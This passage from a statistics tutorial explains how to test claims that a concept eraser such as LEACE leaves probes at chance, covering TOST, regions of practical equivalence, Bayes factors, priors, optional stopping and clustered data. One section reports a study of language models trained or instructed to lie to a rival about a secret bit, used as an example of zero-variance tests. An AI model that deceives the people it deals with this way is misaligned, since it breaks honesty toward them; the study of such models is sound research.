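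Planning for a true accuracy of exactly 50% is often too optimistic. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, the required sample grows as the expected effect gets closer to the margin. For a true residual accuracy of θ that isn't very close to zero, the formula is roughly

n ≈ 1.55 / (δ − θ)²

With a 2 pp margin, 80% power takes about 7,000 people if the true residual accuracy is 0.5 pp, 15,500 if it is 1 pp and 62,000 if it is 1.5 pp.

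This matters for LEACE. Under He and colleagues' formula, a probe could still score 0.9 percentage points above chance on new people, even when LEACE is fitted on 305,000 records. Showing that a probe with a true accuracy of 50.9% is within 2 points of chance would take about 12,800 test people. With 4,000, the probe would pass the equivalence test only 38% of the time.

### When the variance is zero

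TOST divides by a standard error, so it can't be computed when that standard error is zero. Jayabahu ran into this problem when comparing two ways of making language models deceive. Each model was given a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Some models learned to do this through rewards, and others were instructed to do it. Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret bit when the model was talking to an ally, then tested them when it was talking to a rival.

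In eight matched pairs of a rewarded and an instructed model, every probe had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning that it ranked the rival trials exactly backwards. All eight differences between paired models were therefore zero, with no variance. The test statistics for a paired equivalence test with a margin of ±0.05 would be −0.05/0 and 0.05/0. Software that treats these as infinite would report p = 0, which looks like the strongest possible pass. Jayabahu describes the test as "undefined rather than passed".

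Eight ties are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem, because AUROC can't go below zero. Two models can both have an AUROC of 0.000 and still differ in how far apart their scores are. Even if the pairs were independent, eight ties out of eight would be compatible with up to 31% of further pairs not tying (at 95% confidence). Two other measures weren't at a limit, and were tested with the same ±0.05 margin. The models passed the equivalence test for how uncertain their answers to rivals were. They didn't pass it for a measure of the direction the probes used, where the 90% interval ran from −0.009 to 0.051.

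In erasure, the same failure can occur with a single probe that gives everyone the same score. Every bootstrap sample then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the interval is a single point that fits inside any margin.

The binomial test on accuracy can also mislead, although it doesn't break down in this way. If a probe labels all 4,000 people as women, the formula still gives the usual standard error of 0.79 pp, and the probe passes with p ≈ 0.006 whatever the representation contains. Before running TOST, the researcher should therefore check on the validation data that the probe's answers and scores vary.

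Exact ties can also arise when comparing two erasers. If the probes for both erasers are right about exactly the same people, the difference in accuracy is zero for every person and so is its standard error. The researcher can still put a limit on the difference by counting the people on whom only one of the probes is right, since the two accuracies can't differ by more than the share of such people. If there are none among n people, the 95% upper limit for that share is

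1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For 4,000 people this is 0.075%, so the erasers' accuracies differ by less than 0.1 pp for these two probes. Jayabahu uses the same limit for an experiment in which changing a deceptive model's internal representations produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The result doesn't show that the change never works, but it does show that it works at most about 0.3% of the time.

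## Using a region of practical equivalence

The two one-sided tests (TOST) gave a p-value of 0.08 for the probe with 2,036 correct answers out of 4,000. TOST cannot give the probability that the true accuracy is 52% or more, though readers often mistake the p-value for it. A Bayesian analysis can give that probability, but the researcher must first specify how plausible each accuracy was before the test. The margin then becomes a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of accuracies that the researcher treats as equal to chance. Here the ROPE runs from 48% to 52%, for the same reasons that the margin was set at 2 percentage points.

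### From prior to posterior

The prior is a probability distribution over the probe's possible true accuracies, chosen before seeing the score. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(s, t), which gives an accuracy a a density proportional to

a^(s−1) × (1 − a)^(t−1)

With s = t = 1, the density is flat, so every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. If the probe gets k of n people right, the probability of that result is proportional to a^k × (1 − a)^(n−k). Bayes' rule combines this with the prior density by multiplication to give the posterior, which describes how plausible each accuracy is after the test. The posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(s + k, t + n − k), so the prior acts like s extra right answers and t extra wrong ones.

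With a flat prior, 2,036 right and 1,964 wrong answers give a Beta(2037, 1965) posterior. It is almost exactly a bell curve, with a mean of 50.9% and a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. About 91.8% of the posterior probability lies between 48% and 52%, 8.2% lies above 52%, and only about 0.01% lies below 48%.

The 95% highest-density interval (HDI) is the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior. Every accuracy inside it has a higher density than any accuracy outside it. For this probe, the HDI runs from 49.4% to 52.4% accuracy.

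### Two decision rules

*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* sets out the psychologist John Kruschke's rule for comparing this interval with the region. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts chance accuracy for practical purposes. If the whole interval lies outside, the researcher rejects chance accuracy. If the two partly overlap, the researcher stays undecided. The interval here reaches 52.4%, so the result is undecided.

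An interval can lie inside the region without containing 50%. With 8,144 correct predictions out of 16,000, the interval runs from 50.1% to 51.7%. The researcher would accept practical equivalence even though exactly 50% is not among the most plausible values.

The other rule uses the posterior probability directly. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) declare two classifiers practically equivalent when more than 95% of the posterior for their difference lies inside the region. With 91.8% inside, the probe does not meet this rule either.

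Benavoli and colleagues derive the 95% threshold by assigning a loss of 20 to a wrong decision and a loss of 1 to making no decision. If the probability inside the region is P, claiming equivalence has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − P), which is less than 1 only when P is above 0.95. A hospital that thinks a false claim of erasure is 100 times as bad as making no decision should require 99%. At a ratio of 10 to 1, 90% would be enough and this probe would pass, so the researcher has to fix the ratio in advance, like the margin.

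### Why the results resemble TOST

The result agrees with TOST because of an identity between the binomial and beta distributions. At a true accuracy of a, the probability of k or fewer right answers out of n equals the share of Beta(k + 1, n − k) above a. The exact p-value of 0.084 is therefore the share of Beta(2037, 1964) above 52%. A flat prior gives the posterior Beta(2037, 1965), whose second parameter is larger by one, equivalent to one more wrong answer. Its share above 52% is 0.082.

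| Rule | Scores out of 4,000 that pass | How often a perfect eraser passes | How often a probe with 52% true accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact TOST at the 5% level | 1,973 to 2,027 | 62% | 4.8% |
| More than 95% of the posterior inside the region | 1,973 to 2,027 | 62% | 4.8% |
| 95% HDI inside the region | 1,982 to 2,018 | 44% | 2.5% |

The interval rule is stricter than TOST because it uses a 95% interval, while TOST corresponds to a 90% interval. To have an 80% chance of passing a perfect eraser, the interval rule needs about 6,570 people, compared with about 5,350 for TOST.

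The probability rule can also be stricter than TOST when the test set is small, because it adds the two tails together. If a probe classifies exactly 1,000 of 2,000 people correctly, about 3.7% of the posterior lies beyond each limit. This result passes TOST because each tail is below 5%, but it fails the probability rule because only 92.7% of the posterior lies inside the region. With this region and a flat prior, no score can pass either Bayesian rule if the test set has fewer than about 2,400 people.

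Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, tested how much of the difference between such methods comes from their thresholds. They simulated comparisons between two group means and adjusted the level of the HDI until the interval rule wrongly declared equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference was at the edge of the margin. After this adjustment, the rule and an optimal frequentist equivalence test declared equivalence almost equally often, and the width of the prior made no visible difference. The required level ranged from 34% to 94%. They suspect it approaches 90% in large samples, and 90% is about right for the probe.

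Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues reply in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that this has little bearing on how researchers use the methods. Researchers normally use the conventional thresholds, where the gap between 44% and 62% in the table is real. The gap is a reason to choose the threshold deliberately, but it doesn't show that one kind of statistics is better than the other at finding equivalence.

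### When the prior changes the verdict

With 4,000 records, replacing the flat prior with another vague one makes almost no difference. An informative prior, which carries as much weight as hundreds or thousands of records, can change the conclusion. The table shows the results of using three priors with the same 2,036 correct answers.

| Prior | Share of the prior inside the region | 95% HDI after the test | Share of the posterior inside the region |
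|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 4% | 49.4% to 52.4% | 92% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1000, 1000) | 93% | 49.3% to 51.9% | 98.5% |
| Sceptical, Beta(530, 470) | 26% | 49.9% to 52.7% | 83% |

The optimistic prior turns an undecided result into a pass under both rules, because it adds 2,000 imagined people on whom the probe was right exactly half the time. It also removes TOST's protection against false passes. Under the probability rule, any score up to 2,056 would now pass, and a probe with a true accuracy of 52% would score that low about 23% of the time. A prior centred on 50% is also hard to defend for LEACE, because the eraser usually leaves a small difference between the class means of new people.

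An informative prior is reasonable if it summarises real tests. Suppose that in an earlier test with the same eraser, the same probe classified 530 of 1,000 comparable people correctly. Starting from the sceptical prior is then nearly the same as pooling the two test sets, and a critic can ask whether the earlier people were comparable. Without such records, the researcher should use a flat prior for the main verdict and report results from any other prior as a sensitivity check.

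### How researchers have used the region on classifiers

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all, using a region of practical equivalence of ±1 percentage point for the difference in accuracy. An ordinary significance test found no significant difference in 341 comparisons. Only 74 of these had more than 95% of the posterior inside the region. The other 267, more than three-quarters, were undecided, so a claim of equivalence would have had too little support. Of the 199 significant differences, six were practically equivalent.

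These verdicts come mostly from the region of practical equivalence, which the ordinary test lacks, rather than from Bayesian statistics. With the study's prior, the posterior is numerically identical to the distribution used in the ordinary test, a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets. TOST with the same limits would have passed all 80 equivalent pairs, because each tail of the posterior was below 5%.

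Forty of the 74 came from a single pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. Corani and colleagues also analysed this pair across all the datasets together. The modified tree was significantly more accurate on a signed-rank test, which uses the direction and rank order of the differences. The differences were consistent but so small that the probability of practical equivalence under their model was essentially 100%. Halving the region to ±0.5 pp did not change this result, and they saw no point in narrowing it further. A narrower region may be useful for erasure if an attacker has many posts by each person.

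They also simulated classifiers whose accuracies typically differed by 0.5 percentage points. With 50 datasets, the signed-rank test rejected equality in about a quarter of the simulations. The model's result was equivalence in about 40% and a practical difference in none. Corani and colleagues warn against running the ordinary test against each limit of the region and claiming equivalence when neither test is significant. TOST requires both of its tests to be significant.

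One suggestion for results that fall short of 95% is to read the probabilities as odds, with odds above 3 as positive evidence and above 20 as strong. The probe's odds of lying inside the region are about 11 to 1. These odds include the prior odds, which a Bayes factor for an interval null would divide out.

### Criticisms of the rules

Kelter (2020), in *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing*, objects that the interval rule cannot distinguish between two posteriors that lie wholly inside the region. A probe that gets 2,018 of 4,000 predictions right has an interval from 48.9% to just under 52.0%, and one that gets 20,000 of 40,000 right has an interval from 49.5% to 50.5%. Both pass, though the second result is far stronger.

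One reply is that the verdict isn't meant to carry all the information. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis* describes a yes-or-no decision as reducing the whole posterior to a single bit, and treats the posterior as the real result. That is fair, but it helps only if the paper claiming erasure reports the posterior. Reporting the posterior probability inside the region helps somewhat, since it is 97.4% for the smaller test and nearly 100% for the larger. But this number can't distinguish between two results that are both nearly 100%. The narrowest region that would pass keeps shrinking as the evidence improves, so it is the better number to add.

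Kelter also notes that the method needs accepted standards for what counts as equivalent, but considers this less serious because psychology has some. A common default there is to treat two groups as equivalent if their means differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations. If a probe's scores for two balanced classes follow equally wide bell curves that far apart, its best possible accuracy is 52.0%, which is 2 pp above chance and matches the 2 pp margin only by coincidence.

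The interval rule's result also depends on the scale used. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that correctly identifies whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47. With a flat prior, the HDI for its success rate runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, entirely above the region of 47% to 53%, so the researcher rejects chance. On the odds scale (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure), the region runs from 0.887 to 1.128 and the HDI from 1.02 to 3.61, so they overlap and the same data are inconclusive.

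Converting success rates to odds changes the set of values with the highest density, because density measures probability per unit of length and the conversion stretches high rates more than low ones. This can make a decided result undecided, or the reverse, but it can't turn an acceptance into a rejection.

For 4,000 people, the choice of scale makes little difference. The interval rule passes scores from 1,982 to 2,018 on the accuracy scale and from 1,983 to 2,019 on the odds scale. Even this difference is easy to avoid. Etz and colleagues recommend using either an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end or the probability inside the region, neither of which depends on the scale. The probability rule is simpler for a probe.

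### Plotting the decision against the width

A reader who disagrees with the 2 pp limit can see the consequences from a plot of the posterior probability inside the region against its half-width, r. In Python, with SciPy's beta distribution, the height of the curve for the running example is

`beta.cdf(0.5 + r, 2037, 1965) - beta.cdf(0.5 - r, 2037, 1965)`

where r is a fraction, so 0.02 means 2 pp. The researcher calculates this for values of r from 0 to 0.05, then draws a horizontal line at 95% and a vertical line at the preset half-width. The probe passes if the curve is above the horizontal line where it crosses the vertical one. *how much of bayesian posterior* (2013), a post on the blog for Kruschke's textbook, gives R code that draws a similar curve beside the posterior.

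| Half-width of the region | 2,036 right of 4,000 | 8,144 right of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 27% | 16% |
| 1 pp | 54% | 60% |
| 1.5 pp | 78% | 94% |
| 2 pp | 92% | 99.7% |
| 2.5 pp | 98% | over 99.9% |

The curve for 4,000 people crosses 95% at 2.20 pp, which is also the exclusion bound from TOST. The curve for 16,000 people crosses 95% at 1.55 pp. At 0.5 pp, the probability is lower for the larger test because it gives stronger evidence that the true accuracy is more than 0.5 pp above chance.

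The same plot can show the interval rule's verdicts as coloured bands along the horizontal axis. For 4,000 people, the rule gives no decision below 2.45 pp and equivalence above it. For 16,000 people, it gives a rejection of chance below 0.13 pp, no decision from there to 1.67 pp, and equivalence above that.

*Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* recommends showing how the result varies with the region's width when the interval is only moderately narrow and close to the null value, as it is for the 4,000 people. If the interval is very narrow or far from chance, any reasonable region gives the same verdict. But the vertical line has to stay at the planned width, because moving it to 2.3 pp would make this probe pass the probability rule.

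## Using Bayes factors as evidence for chance performance

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the same data. For a probe, one hypothesis is that its true accuracy is at chance and the other is that it isn't. The Bayes factor for the null is

BF01 = (probability of the data if the probe is at chance) / (probability of the data if it is not)

A BF01 of 5 means the data are five times as probable under chance as under the alternative. A BF01 of 0.2 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means the data are about equally probable under both. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence for chance performance, which makes it attractive for claims of erasure.

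The hypothesis that accuracy differs from chance does not specify by how much, and true accuracies of 50.5% and 90% predict very different scores. The researcher therefore has to say how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test, and this choice decides the result for the 2,036 correct answers out of 4,000.

### Exactly 50% against any other accuracy

The simplest alternative treats every true accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The probability of k right answers out of n, averaged over all these accuracies, is

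C(n,k) × ∫ aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ da = 1/(n + 1)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The integral from 0 to 1 equals k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which cancels C(n,k) except for the factor n + 1. Under this alternative, each of the 4,001 possible scores therefore has the same probability, about 0.025%. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the probability of getting 2,036 right is C(n,k) × 0.5ⁿ, or about 0.66%. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

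BF01 = (n + 1) × C(n,k) × 0.5ⁿ ≈ 26

The posterior distribution gives the same number. As Kelter explains, a point-null Bayes factor equals the height of the posterior density at the null value divided by the height of the prior density there (the Savage–Dickey ratio). At 50%, the flat prior has a height of 1 and the posterior a height of about 26, so the ratio is about 26.

A Bayes factor of 26 multiplies the odds that someone held before the test, so it does not mean that perfect erasure is 26 times as probable as a leak. If a critic of LEACE had given perfect erasure a 1% chance, the data would raise that to about 21%. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, reviewed 167 articles, mostly from psychology, and found that about 20% made this mistake of interpreting a Bayes factor as the odds of the hypotheses themselves, and 89% had at least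 one questionable practice of some kind.

### Why a vague alternative favours chance

The flat alternative puts 96% of its probability on accuracies below 48% or above 52%. Most of its probability is on scores like 70% or 90%, which almost nobody expects from a probe after a competent erasure. The probe scored 50.9%, and the Bayes factor favors chance mainly because the alternative puts so little probability near that score.

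A more realistic alternative allows only small leaks. A half-normal prior is the upper half of a bell curve. Here it starts at 50% accuracy, where it is highest, and a scale of 2 pp puts about 68% of its probability between 50% and 52% and 95% below 54%. Writing τ for the scale, s for the standard error at chance (0.79 pp), z for the number of standard errors by which the score exceeds 50% (1.14), and w for τ²/(s² + τ²), the Bayes factor is approximately

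BF01 = exp(−wz²/2) / (2√(1 − w) × Φ(z√w))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a scale of 2 pp this comes to 0.91, which is no evidence either way.

Even a probe with exactly 2,000 right answers would give a Bayes factor of only 2.7 in favour of chance over these small leaks, compared with 50 over the flat alternative. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes a similar case in an imagined learning experiment, where two conditions have identical average scores but the data are still inconclusive because the measurements are too noisy.

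According to *On Bayes factor functions* (2025), when chance is true and the alternative gives some weight to effects very close to chance, evidence for chance grows only with about the square root of the sample size, while evidence for a real effect grows exponentially. A probe that gets exactly half its answers right needs about 62,000 test people to reach a BF01 of 10 against small leaks.

### Testing the margin instead of exactly 50%

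An interval-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that accuracy lies inside the margin with the hypothesis that it lies outside. *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses* (Morey and Rouder, 2011) discusses this approach for psychology. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) uses Bayes' rule to prove a simple connection between the interval-null Bayes factor and the region of practical equivalence.

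Suppose the prior puts a probability of q inside the margin. Let m₀ be the probability of the data averaged over the accuracies inside the margin, and m₁ the same average over those outside. The posterior probability of being inside is then

q·m₀ / (q·m₀ + (1 − q)·m₁)

and the posterior odds are q/(1 − q) × m₀/m₁. The last ratio is the interval-null Bayes factor, so it equals the posterior odds of lying inside the margin divided by the prior odds.

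With a flat prior, the odds of lying inside the margin are 1 to 24 before the test and about 11.2 to 1 after it, so the Bayes factor is 11.2 × 24, or about 270. With the half-normal prior, the odds are 2.15 to 1 before the test and about 16.7 to 1 after it, so the Bayes factor is only about 7.8.

| Prior for the true accuracy | Exactly 50% against the alternative | Inside the margin against outside | Posterior probability inside the margin |
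|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 pp | 0.67 | 3.9 | 99% |
| Half-normal, scale 2 pp | 0.91 | 7.8 | 94% |
| Half-normal, scale 5 pp | 2.0 | 23 | 91% |
| Half-normal, scale 10 pp | 3.8 | 52 | 91% |
| Flat from 50% to 100% | 15 | 230 | 91% |
| Flat from 0% to 100% | 26 | 270 | 92% |

Down the table, the point-null factor rises about 40-fold and the interval-null factor about 70-fold, but the posterior probability hardly changes. Liao and colleagues explain that widening the prior makes the accuracies outside the margin predict the data worse, which raises the Bayes factor, but also lowers the prior probability of being inside the margin. These two effects nearly cancel in the posterior, which the region rules use, but a Bayes factor removes the prior odds and so reflects only the first effect.

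The Bayes factor also depends on the margin. Liao and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks, measuring the effect on deaths as a log odds ratio. With a margin of 0.1, the Bayes factor was 36 in favour of an effect outside the margin. With a margin of 0.3, it was 2.4 in favour of an effect inside the margin, although part of this change came from the prior, which the study scaled with the margin.

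### Which version fits a claim of erasure

The larger invented test, in which 8,144 of 16,000 answers were right and the leak was statistically significant, separates the versions more clearly.

| Bayes factor | 2,036 of 4,000 | 8,144 of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% against a flat alternative | 26 for chance | 7.6 for chance |
| Exactly 50% against leaks of about 2 pp | 0.91, neither | 4.6 for a leak |
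| Inside the margin against outside, half-normal prior | 7.8 for inside | 265 for inside |

With 16,000 people, two researchers could analyze the same answers using priors of different widths, and one could report moderate evidence for perfect erasure while the other reported moderate evidence against it. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that for any significant two-sided result in a normal model with known variance, some prior widths lead to a Bayes factor that favors the null and others to one that counts against it.

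The interval version is stable here because it tests the claim that researchers usually want to make. After LEACE, the true accuracy on new people is probably close to 50% but not exactly 50%. Evidence that 50% predicts the data better than a wide range of large leaks does little to show whether the true accuracy is 50.9% or 52.5%. Patra and Jha point out more generally that a Bayes factor favouring an effect of exactly zero does not by itself show practical equivalence.

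A point null is reasonable when a probe's true accuracy could plausibly be exactly chance. For example, if a researcher shuffles the labels before training, a correct procedure should produce a probe with no true advantage over chance. Strong evidence against 50% would then reveal a mistake in the procedure.

Dienes (2020), in *How to use and report Bayesian hypothesis tests*, recommends using the posterior probability that the effect lies inside the null interval when researchers can name the smallest effect of interest, and a Bayes factor when they know only the rough size of a likely effect. By this advice, the conclusion in the biographies example should rest on the posterior probability, because the plan already has a margin of 2 pp. The interval-null Bayes factor is also useful because it shows how far the new data moved the odds.

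### How brain-decoding researchers use Bayes factors

Neuroscientists face almost the same problem as people who test erasers. They train classifiers on recordings of brain activity to predict, for example, what colour someone is looking at, and sometimes want to show that the recordings contain no such information at a particular moment.

Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020) ran a typical analysis in *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*. They recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and compared classifiers' accuracy with the chance level of 50% at each moment. For the alternative hypothesis, they used the default in much psychology software, a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.707. This resembles a bell curve with much heavier tails, and half its probability lies within 0.707 standard deviations of chance. They treated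 Bayes factors above 3 as evidence for decoding, above 10 as stronger evidence, and below 1/3 as evidence for chance.

The threshold of 3 goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Dienes notes that a p-value of 0.05 often corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3 when the observed effect is roughly the size expected, though this isn't guaranteed. Authors also use different verbal labels for the same Bayes factor. In the scales that Kelter compares, a factor between 3 and 10 is "substantial", "moderate" or "weak to moderate".

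A threshold of 3 is too lenient for an erasure claim. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 52%, exactly at the margin. With 4,000 people and the half-normal prior of 2 pp, the interval-null factor would exceed 3 in favour of erasure about 20% of the time. With the flat prior, it would do so about 89% of the time. The same probe would pass the two one-sided tests 4.8% of the time. A researcher who uses a Bayes factor to decide whether a concept has been erased should calculate this error rate and choose the threshold from it.

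Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding*, tested how the choice of prior affects such analyses. They reanalysed magnetic brain recordings from 18 people who saw red and green shapes, running a Bayesian t-test across participants at each moment. Changing the width of the prior affected their results little, but changing the smallest effect allowed under the alternative affected them a lot. Evidence for chance before the shapes appeared was weaker when this minimum was zero or 0.2 standard deviations of accuracy between participants than when it was 0.5 or 0.8.

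Teichmann and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of effect size and number of participants. When the alternative started at zero, substantial evidence for chance was almost impossible to find, even if the true effect was zero. When it started at 0.5, small samples were enough. But if the true effect lay between zero and 0.5, even large samples were sometimes inconclusive. They recommend the default width of 0.707 with a lower limit of 0.5.

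Although the software's name for this setting is "null interval", the null hypothesis is still exactly chance, and effects between zero and 0.5 belong to neither hypothesis. After erasure, a real leak that falls between the two hypotheses can therefore produce strong evidence for "chance". If the half-normal alternative for the biographies starts at the margin and includes only leaks above 2 pp, BF01 is about 5 for the 4,000 people and 39 for the 16,000, even though the larger test detected a leak. The 39 means only that exact chance predicts the score much better than leaks above 2 pp do.

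The limit of 0.5 also shouldn't carry over to erasure. Teichmann and colleagues support it with earlier recordings, where the largest effect size before a picture appeared, when there was nothing to decode, averaged 0.39. Sampling noise alone could produce much of that. With 18 participants, an effect size has a standard error of about 0.24, so the highest of ten independent readings would average about 0.36 if the true effect were zero. The limit is therefore close to a detection margin. In percentage points, it also grows as participants differ more. An effect size of 0.5 is 2 pp if accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 pp across participants, and 5 pp if the standard deviation is 10 pp.

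A smoother way to separate the hypotheses is to use a prior whose density falls to zero at chance, as *On Bayes factor functions* describes. If the density near chance rises with the square of the distance from it, evidence for a true null grows with n^1.5 instead of √n. Quadrupling the number of people then multiplies the evidence by about eight instead of two. This makes chance performance easier to support, but only against an alternative that treats the smallest leaks as implausible.

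### Choosing the alternative and reporting its effect

The alternative hypothesis in an erasure test should describe the leaks that a knowledgeable critic would expect. Dienes suggests three shapes for its prior, depending on what the researcher knows. A researcher who has a rough estimate of the effect can use it as the scale of a half-normal prior. If only a maximum is known, the prior can be flat from zero to that maximum. If effects should cluster around a known value, the prior can be normal, centred on that value with a standard deviation of half of it.

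For an eraser like LEACE, the rough formula by He and colleagues can be used to estimate the linear leak. With 768 dimensions, 40,000 records for fitting the eraser and 10,000 for the attacker, it gives a leak of up to 2.5 pp, so a half-normal scale of about 2 pp is reasonable. The probe's accuracy before erasure can be used as a maximum. If it was 90%, a flat alternative from 50% to 90% gives a BF01 of about 12 for the 2,036 right answers. The researcher should use the more specific alternative when evidence supports it, because a vaguer one favours the eraser.

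A workable procedure is:

1. State whether the null is exactly 50% or the whole margin, and whether the alternative includes scores below chance.
2. Choose the alternative's shape and scale from theory, earlier tests or the probe's accuracy before erasure, and record the reason before scoring the test set.
3. Calculate what a perfect eraser could achieve. If the planned test can't give convincing evidence, enlarge it or expect an inconclusive result.
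4. Repeat the calculation over a range of scales that critics might defend, and report the whole range.
5. Report the posterior probability inside the margin and the confidence interval beside the Bayes factor.

The third step would have shown that, with 4,000 biographies and a perfect eraser, the point-null factor against small leaks reaches 3 only about 44% of the time, when the probe gets 1,995 or fewer right. The factor keeps rising as the score falls, reaching 5.7 at 1,960, because the alternative includes only above-chance accuracies and so predicts low scores badly. A one-sided alternative therefore needs the same check on validation data as a one-sided test.

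For the fourth step, *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute the Bayes factor under each of a set of plausible priors. This can take a lot of computation in complex models, but for one probe it only requires evaluating the formula above at different scales. In an example from depression research, Tendeiro et al. report a default Bayes factor of 3.7 in favour of no difference between two groups. Other prior widths gave values from about 3 to 7 over much of the range they plotted. This supports the direction of the result, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the prior.

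For the biographies, the researcher might write: "BF01 for exactly 50% accuracy against leaks of about 2 percentage points is 0.91. It stays between 0.65 and 2.0 for scales from 0.5 to 5 points, so the data do not distinguish perfect erasure from a small leak. The Bayes factor for an accuracy inside the margin is 7.8 and ranges from 2.5 to 23 over the same scales."

### The dispute over default priors

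Researchers often use a software default to avoid defending a prior of their own. A default does make studies easier to compare, and nobody can adjust it to suit a particular result.

Dienes objects that there is "no default theory in science", so a default prior is relevant only if it matches what the theory under test predicts. Jeffreys would probably not have disagreed. He chose the Cauchy prior largely for practical reasons, such as that it gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1 when the data are completely uninformative, and *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* notes that he had no philosophical objection to more informed priors.

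Some defaults also imply beliefs that few people hold. Under another prior named after Jeffreys, used for testing whether a coin is fair, the coin is ten times as likely to have a heads rate below 1% or above 99% as one between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that is favourable if the prior is right, and most refused. Using this prior for the 2,036 right answers would raise the Bayes factor in favour of exactly 50% from 26 to about 41.

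For erasure, a default is acceptable as one entry in the sensitivity range, but it should not supply the main result.

### Stopping when the factor is large enough

A researcher might test 500 people, calculate the Bayes factor, and add more people until it passes a threshold. With ordinary p-values, this practice, called optional stopping, raises the false positive rate. Several authors recommend it with Bayes factors. *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (Dienes, 2016) holds that Bayes factors keep their meaning regardless of optional stopping, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that an experimenter who stops this way without disclosing it cannot fool anyone. For the brain recordings, Teichmann and colleagues calculate that stopping once 80% of the moments had Bayes factors above 6 or below 1/6 would have ended data collection after nine participants instead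 of 18.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayes factors can handle optional stopping, each with different consequences for a probe.

If the prior is fixed, the stopping rule doesn't change the Bayes factor. The probability of a probe's particular sequence of answers under each hypothesis is the same whether the researcher planned to stop there or decided to after looking. This doesn't hold for some default priors, including the Jeffreys prior for coin flips, because they depend on the stopping rule.

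Another meaning is calibration, which means that among many studies ending with odds of 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis should be true ten times as often as the other. De Heide and Grünwald repeated simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, in which sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The odds were calibrated when the simulated effects were drawn from the prior. When the simulations used a default prior and one fixed, realistic effect, the odds were slightly miscalibrated with a fixed sample size and much more so with optional stopping.

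The third meaning concerns error rates. If the null is exactly 50%, the probability of ever reaching a factor of 20 against it is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks. But this only limits false reports of a leak. For erasure, the harmful mistake is to report chance performance when gender is still predictable, and the guarantee against that mistake holds only on average over all the leaks in the alternative. A flat alternative consists mostly of huge leaks that any test would catch, so the average error rate can be low even if the test often misses small leaks. If a probe's true accuracy is 52%, a single look after 400 people gives a factor of at least 10 in favour of exactly 50% about 52% of the time, and every further look is another opportunity to stop. An interval null generally lacks even the guarantee against false reports of a leak, because it contains many possible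 accuracies.

Researchers can still use a stopping rule if they work out its error rates first. De Heide and Grünwald describe simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues of a Bayesian t-test that stopped once the odds passed a threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 7, the test missed effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations less than 4% of the time and needed fewer observations on average than an ordinary t-test. For a probe, researchers can simulate the whole stopping rule at true accuracies of 48% and 52%, and raise the threshold until they would declare erasure no more than 5% of the time. In probing, all the test records often already exist, and then it is simpler to score them all at once.

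## Counting independent observations

The calculations so far have treated the 4,000 answers as independent, which is reasonable when each comes from a different person. Suppose instead that the test set holds 4,000 posts by 400 people, ten from each. The usual formula still gives a standard error of 0.79 percentage points (pp), but the true standard error is larger because ten posts by one person provide less information than ten posts by ten people.

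Counting dependent observations as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. In an ordinary significance test, this makes researchers report leaks that aren't there, which counts against the eraser. In an equivalence test it favours the eraser, because the narrow interval fits inside the margin too easily.

### Several records from one person

Because one author's posts share a writing style, a probe's predictions for them tend to be right or wrong together, even if erasure has removed all information about gender.

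Let ρ be the correlation between the probe being right about one post and being right about another by the same person. With m posts per person, the variance of the accuracy exceeds the usual formula by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten posts per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 4,000 posts are equivalent to about 4,000/2.8 ≈ 1,430 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, to 1.32 pp, and the 90% interval extends 2.2 pp on each side of the score, so no score can pass with a 2 pp margin. A researcher who overlooked the clustering would still pass any score from 1,973 to 2,027 correct answers.

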